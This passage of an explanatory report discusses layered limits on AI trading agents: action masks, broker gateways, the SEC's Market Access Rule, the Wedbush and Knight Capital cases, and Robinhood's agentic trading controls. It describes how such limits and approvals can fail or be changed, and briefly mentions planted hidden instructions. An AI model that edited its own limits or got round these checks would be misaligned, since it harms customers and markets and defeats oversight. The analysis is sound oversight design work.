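Equal limits can also cause rejections. They work for a fixed number of shares if both sides count the same way, but when the limit is in dollars, small differences in price data can cause the broker to reject an order that the mask allows. Suppose both limits are $25,000 and the mask values 500 shares at $50, which puts the order exactly at the limit. If the broker's feed shows $50.01, the order is worth $25,005 and the broker rejects it. Position limits have the same problem when one side receives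 a fill report slightly before the other.

A price change can also alter which limit is tighter, even if nobody edits a setting. The internal position limit of 1,000 shares is worth $50,000 when the share trades at $50, below the broker's $100,000 credit threshold. If the price rises above $100, the same 1,000 shares exceed the threshold, and the broker may reject purchases that the mask allows. A firm that halts its agent after a rejection has to recheck which limit is tighter whenever prices or settings change.

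The reason for the rejection also matters. In this example, a rejection under the exchange's collar could mean that the price feed failed, or just that the market moved while the order was on its way. It doesn't mean that the mask failed, because the internal limit doesn't check prices.

Because of the gap between the limits, an agent whose mask fails can send orders of up to 1,000 shares without having them rejected. A wider gap lets larger errors through. Citigroup's soft block on each stock order was $50 million and its hard block was $2 billion, so the bank depended mostly on one person reading a list of warnings to catch errors between those sizes. A firm can keep a safe gap at the broker and still catch smaller errors by having its own order system halt the agent whenever an outgoing order exceeds 500 shares. That check has to come after any code that could change the order, and it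 should get its limit from a different source than the mask does.

An alarm also has to prompt a response. Knight's system began sending error emails containing the message "Power Peg disabled" at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these emails could have prevented the disaster.

### When a check blocks the wrong order

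Every layer also blocks some good orders. If each layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of good orders, independently of the others, two layers block about 1% and three about 1.5%. An extra layer can therefore cost the firm more than it saves. Suppose that 100 orders in every million are bad, and that each layer misses 1% of them, with 10% of those misses due to causes that all the layers share. In about 125 million orders, a third layer then stops one more bad order and wrongly blocks roughly 620,000 good ones. If each wrong block costs $50 of profit, the firm loses about $31 million for each extra bad order it stops. That might be worthwhile for an error the size of Knight's, but not for a typical one. These figures are invented, and a layer that shares no causes of failure with the others, or blocks fewer good orders, would do better.

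A wrong block does the most harm when the order would have reduced a risk. One example is the agent described earlier that cannot sell 1,500 shares because of a 1,000-share cap. Another is blocking one order of an offsetting pair. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required the bank to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit, although together they would have offset each other. Staff split the purchase and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, but noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

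A misapplied limit can also slow a trade that protects the firm. In November 2020, a software update at Citigroup applied price limits meant for clients' orders to the bank's own trades. One of these was a basket a trader was using to offset the risk of a $12.5 million purchase from a client. The orders filled slowly until the trader and a colleague found the cause, and the bank suffered a minor loss.

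One remedy is to let an agent exceed the order-size limit when it is reducing a position. An agent that holds 1,500 shares could then sell them all at once, provided the broker's cap allows it. This exemption makes errors in the position record more dangerous. If the record shows 1,500 shares but the agent holds none, the exemption allows a short sale of 1,500, three times the normal maximum. The firm can reduce this danger by granting the exemption only when its own record matches the broker's.

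If an automatic halt stops all of an agent's orders while it holds 1,000 shares, the agent keeps the risk of those shares until somebody sells them. A halt can instead block only the orders that would increase the position, but if a wrong position record triggered the halt, the software can't reliably tell which orders those are. In that case, it is safer to stop all the agent's orders and have a person close the position using the broker's records.

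## Who controls each layer

Several organisations set the limits on a single order. The table shows who usually sets each limit in the United States when a trading firm sends share orders through a separate broker.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can change it, and how fast | Who can inspect it | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask or safety filter | Trading firm, or a developer working for it | Anyone with access to its code or settings, often in minutes | The firm, and anyone it allows | The firm, which bears the loss |
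| Broker's gateway | Broker | Authorised broker staff, during the trading day | Broker, SEC and FINRA | Broker |
| Exchange's adjustable risk tools | Broker, or the exchange by default | Broker, often during the day | Broker and exchange | Broker, if it uses them for required checks |
| Exchange's price collar | Exchange | Exchange, by filing a rule change with the SEC | Anyone can read the rule | Exchange |
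| LULD bands | Stock exchanges and FINRA, jointly | The same group, with SEC approval | Anyone can read the plan | The exchanges and other venues that apply them |

A firm's own limits are the easiest to change. If the mask reads its maximum order size from a settings file, anyone who can edit the file can raise the limit from 500 shares to 5,000 in seconds. The firm should deny that access to the agent, and preferably also to traders who would profit from a higher limit.

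When a trading firm uses an agent developed by another company, the developer controls the policy through its training, and the firm controls the software that turns the policy's output into orders. If the developer updates a language model that it hosts, the agent may trade differently the next day even though the limits haven't changed. The firm usually can't inspect the new weights, but if the developer lets it choose when to switch, it can repeat its tests first.

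Regulators move much more slowly. Brokers had to comply with the Market Access Rule eighteen months after the SEC proposed it. The SEC can act faster for a single broker, because the rule lets it grant an exemption by order when this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors.

### The clause on direct and exclusive control

The Code of Federal Regulations puts the required checks "under the direct and exclusive control of the broker or dealer" that has market access. According to the SEC, the broker's staff must be able to watch the checks in real time, and only they may adjust them. If a customer's agent reaches its $100,000 credit threshold, the customer can request a higher one, but only the broker can grant it. The SEC's staff allow a broker to raise a threshold that has just blocked an order, as long as the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records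 the reason.

The SEC wrote the clause to end brokers' practice of leaving the checks to customers or outside companies. A broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order it sends and answers for all trading under its identifier. The SEC considered this responsibility too great to delegate, especially to a customer who would be "policing itself".

The SEC accepted that some customers had sophisticated controls, but it barred brokers from relying on technology that a customer or its affiliate had designed, built, maintained or controlled. Some commenters had opposed the ban. One argued that customers' technology could be just as effective as anyone else's, and that a ban might help brokers' own trading desks, because a slow check would delay only the customers' orders. Another suggested that a broker could buy a customer's system and disable the customer's access to it. Customers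 can still add stricter limits of their own.

Other commenters wanted the exchanges to run some of the checks, since an exchange can apply the same check to every order it receives. The SEC kept the main duty with brokers but let exchanges add checks.

### What one broker can hand to another

The clause has one narrow exception. A small broker often sends its customers' orders through a larger broker that has market access. The larger broker may see only one combined account, so it can't tell which investor placed an order or whether that investor has inside information.

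The larger broker may assign some regulatory checks to the smaller one. The SEC's examples include judging whether an investment suits the investor, blocking orders for securities the investor is not allowed to trade, and watching for manipulation. The larger broker must keep the financial checks, such as credit thresholds and limits on price and size.

The larger broker must first investigate and have good reason to believe that the smaller one can run the check better because it knows the investor. The two must sign a contract that names each check, and the larger broker must keep reviewing how well the smaller one performs. The SEC's staff say the smaller broker can't use the exception when it trades for its own account, and that an ordinary agreement for settling trades is probably not specific enough. A broker can't hand over control just because another broker belongs to the same group.

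The larger broker remains responsible for every check it has assigned, even under a valid contract. A hedge fund or an AI developer can take on these checks only if it is a registered broker.

### Tools from vendors and exchanges

An independent vendor or an exchange can design, host and maintain the software that enforces a broker's limits, as long as the broker can monitor it directly and nobody else can adjust it on their own authority. The vendor may enter a new threshold when the broker orders that particular change.

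The vendor must be independent of the customer in substance, not just in legal form. SEC staff say a broker can't simply take the vendor's or customer's word for this. They suggest checking public information about ownership and business ties, following up on anything suspicious, and asking both companies to certify their independence. The software can run on the customer's premises, provided the broker rigorously assesses and monitors its security to make sure the customer can't change it. A broker may use tools it does not control for checks beyond those the rule requires.

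FINRA's 2026 report criticised brokers that let an exchange or alternative trading system "unilaterally set financial thresholds" for their orders. Some had also adopted outside tools without understanding how they worked. FINRA's 2021 report described the problem only for bond orders on alternative trading systems, and noted that some firms weren't sure what their thresholds were. The 2026 finding covers exchanges as well, and all kinds of orders. The wider wording does not show that the problem has become more common, because there is no count of firms.

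An exchange's default setting can create a similar problem. If a broker treats MIAX Pearl's default maximum of 25,000 shares per order as its own size check without considering whether it suits its customers, the broker has let the exchange choose the limit. The broker could probably keep the default if it examined the figure and recorded why it is suitable.

### The case against Wedbush Securities

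In an order against Wedbush Securities, the SEC (2014) found that the broker had let customers control many of its checks from July 2011 until at least January 2013. Wedbush ranked among the five largest firms on Nasdaq by trading volume. About 50 customers with sponsored access traded an average of 10 billion shares a month under its identifier, and some had hundreds or thousands of traders each.

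About 80% of Wedbush's customers used trading platforms that they owned or leased from outside providers. These customers could change or disable settings meant to stop illegal short sales and wash trades, in which a trader buys from itself. Wedbush's staff could view the settings but could not stop customers from changing them.

Shortly before the rule took effect, Wedbush collected emails from many platform providers stating that Wedbush had direct and exclusive control of the settings. The statements were untrue, and Wedbush had no contracts with the providers. It later had providers demonstrate their checks with test orders. These tests could show that a check worked at that moment, but not which settings a particular customer was using. Wedbush kept no record of the settings, so it couldn't tell whether anyone had changed them later.

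Some of the checks failed. One customer repeatedly got around a setting meant to block intermarket sweep orders. Another customer's platform had the wrong list of easy-to-borrow shares, so its short-sale check failed many times.

SEC examiners had warned Wedbush about weak controls in a May 2011 letter and met its executives nine days before the rule took effect. Two of those executives had authority over the firm's market access controls. Part of their bonuses depended on their division's profits, which came largely from the customers' trading volume.

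ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported that Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid a $2.44 million penalty. The two executives, who neither admitted nor denied the findings, paid a little over $85,000 between them, about a fifth of the $415,000 in bonuses they had received during the period.

The same weakness could appear with a learned policy. A customer might show its broker that a mask blocks every order above 500 shares, then the next day deploy a retrained policy with a different mask or none. If the broker doesn't control the software, it might learn of the change only from the orders.

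### Whether an action mask can satisfy the rule

A customer's mask cannot replace the broker's check, because the customer designed it and can change it, and the control clause forbids both. Selling the mask to the broker would not help, because the ban also covers technology that the customer built. If an outside developer supplies the customer's agent and its mask, the broker would have to ask whether the developer's business relationship with the customer could interfere with the check. For example, an AI company that earns large fees from a hedge fund would be a doubtful choice to build the gateway that limits the fund's orders.

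The mask can still influence the threshold the broker chooses. The SEC expects brokers to study a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting the threshold. A history of no orders above 500 shares from an agent supports a low limit at the gateway.

The answer is less clear for a broker that trades for its own account with its own learned policy. The SEC does not appear to have ruled on whether a mask could count towards compliance in this case, so the arguments here are not settled law.

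The first argument for counting the mask is that the broker's staff control both it and the policy, so no customer is policing itself. The mask also runs automatically before any order goes out, as the rule requires. The SEC doesn't prescribe a particular technology or require several layers of checks on the same order. It expected many brokers' existing controls to satisfy most of the rule for their own trading.

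One objection is that the rule requires brokers to prevent orders above their credit or capital thresholds "by rejecting orders", whereas a mask keeps the policy from proposing them in the first place. This objection is fairly weak on its own, since either method keeps the order out of the market.

A stronger objection is that a mask acts before the order system, so it would miss a fault in code that runs after it, just as Knight Capital's checks ahead of its router missed the router's fault. In explaining the rule, the SEC described the broker's controls as applying "immediately before submission" to the exchange, and it also expects them to catch malfunctions.

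The capital threshold is another difficulty because it must cover all of the broker's trading. The broker would have to supply the mask with firm-wide positions and update them after every order, whoever placed it.

Within the firm, the SEC expects only "appropriate broker-dealer personnel" to change the checks. If the engineers who train the policy can change the mask whenever they retrain it, the broker may struggle to show that its risk staff control the limit. Keeping the limit in a separate settings file that only the risk staff can edit would help.

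A mask could therefore reasonably be part of a broker's system, but relying on it alone would be legally and practically risky. The broker can apply the same limits again after the last code that can change an order. This second check takes little computing time and also covers the malfunctions the mask can't catch.

### Customers who connect their own AI agents

In 2026, several American brokers began letting ordinary customers trade through AI agents. Public started on March 31, Robinhood on May 27, Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood has reported about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, according to a separate Finder guide. That is about $8,000 of trading per account.

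Robinhood's own pages show how three parties divide control when a customer connects an outside agent.

| Who | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Customer | The choice of agent, its instructions, the money in its account, whether it needs approval to trade, and when to stop it |
| Robinhood | The account the agent can trade in, the tools it can call, the products it can buy, and the broker's checks on its orders |
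| AI developer | The model's training, and the terms that govern any data the customer shares with it |

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the account opened for it. The broker sets this hard limit, and the customer sets another by deciding how much money to put in that account. If the account holds $50,000 and can't borrow, the agent can't hold more than 1,000 shares at $50, the same position limit as in the opening example.

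The account balance does not cap a single order at 500 shares, and the agent can still lose the money gradually through repeated bad trades. Robinhood's pages on agents do not describe a maximum order size or position that a customer can set. Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched the same day, does have a spending limit that only the customer controls, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026).

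Robinhood also controls which tools agents can use. *Trading with your agent* lists functions for looking up prices and positions and for placing and cancelling share orders. An agent with only these tools can't trade options, even if the customer asks it to. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, though agents still can't place options orders that combine several contracts. The broker can therefore expand what every agent may do without changing the agents.

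One of Robinhood's tools simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. Robinhood does not describe this simulation as a required step, and a warning does not block the order, so the tool works more like an instruction than a hard limit.

The approval step works as a soft block only if Robinhood itself holds each order until the customer taps a button. If the customer only tells the agent to ask first, the model could fail to ask. At launch, customers had to opt in to manual approvals, according to Robinhood (2026). By October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* described approvals as on by default. Customers can still let the agent trade without approval.

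Robinhood customers receive an alert after each trade and can pause trading at any time, but the company's disclosures warn that agents' strategies can move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A customer who reads an alert an hour after the trade may be too late to prevent a loss.

Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place. It also says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Both statements can be true if the team looks only after a problem, but then nobody at the broker watches the agent while it trades.

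The disclaimer concerns the agent and the customer's losses, but the broker must still run the required checks on orders that go to an exchange. The Market Access Rule may not cover orders that go to a wholesaler, so the broker's other legal duties matter more for those orders.

### What House Democrats asked the SEC

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about these products. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31 (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

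In questions about the launch, the members asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies, and whether it had given any of them formal approval or guidance. They also asked which safeguards the SEC required or recommended, and listed trade approval, transaction logs, dispute procedures, and limits on funding, positions and order size. That list includes most of the hard limits a retail customer might want.

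Other questions were about whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses an outside agent, and what liability AI developers have. They also covered when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether either must act in the customer's best interest. The members wrote that AI companies had so far worked "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", although their systems make or enable important investment decisions.

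The members also asked whether models could comply with securities law, and which rules protect the customer data the models receive. They asked about two dangers in the market: many agents making the same trade at once, and agents acting on false information, including hidden instructions planted for a model to read. Finally, they asked whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

The SEC does not appear to have answered publicly. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no response by August 13, two weeks after the deadline. The letter requested information and did not oblige the SEC to act.

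Speaking about AI more generally, Atkins rejected the idea that it needs an entirely new set of rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. He said firms should expect the SEC to examine how they govern and explain their models, not which models they choose. He also said new rules might address how the definition of a broker applies to software-based trading interfaces. That is related to the question about registration but does not answer it.

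### Whether the developer or the broker should carry the duty

One argument for placing duties on whoever trains the agent is that a broker can stop an order for 50,000 shares but can't retrain a model that loses money in small, ordinary orders. The developer can test for that problem before release and correct it. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the losses despite being the party least able to inspect the model.

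A developer may also supply the same model to customers of many brokers. Suppose 100,000 agents running that model each sell 100 shares of one company in response to the same false report. Together they sell 10 million shares, though every order is small and every account is within its limits. If the accounts are split evenly among five brokers, each broker receives orders for only 2 million of those shares. The developer could have tested beforehand how often copies of its model react the same way.

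The developer of a general-purpose model often knows little about a particular trade. It may have no record of the customer's finances, and the customer may have caused the loss by giving the agent reckless instructions. Responsibility is even harder to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it for trading and a customer runs it on a home computer. A broad duty to register could also cover companies whose models only occasionally answer a question about shares.

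A broker can enforce a limit without knowing which model produced the order, so the limit works equally well for a model from a foreign company or one that is no longer maintained. Regulators already examine brokers and can penalise them. The Wedbush case shows the risk of dividing control of a required check, because the broker, the customers and the platform providers could each assume that someone else had the right settings.

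The broker's required checks are a weak safeguard for the customer because they mainly protect the broker and the market. If an agent loses all of a customer's $5,000 without borrowing, the broker loses nothing and may have earned money from the trades. The broker therefore has little financial reason to impose a limit that would have saved the customer $4,000.

On balance, the broker is the better party to enforce hard limits, because it can block an order and the developer usually can't. A developer that offers a model for trading should still have some duties. It could reasonably be required to test the model in simulated markets, publish the results and give notice before changing the model. These duties would not give the developer control over the broker's checks.

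Brokers could also let customers set a maximum order size and position for their agents, and enforce both at the gateway. A customer could set limits of 500 shares per order and 1,000 in total, for example, and the agent could not change either. Many exchanges already give brokers such adjustable limits, so the technology should not be a serious obstacle.
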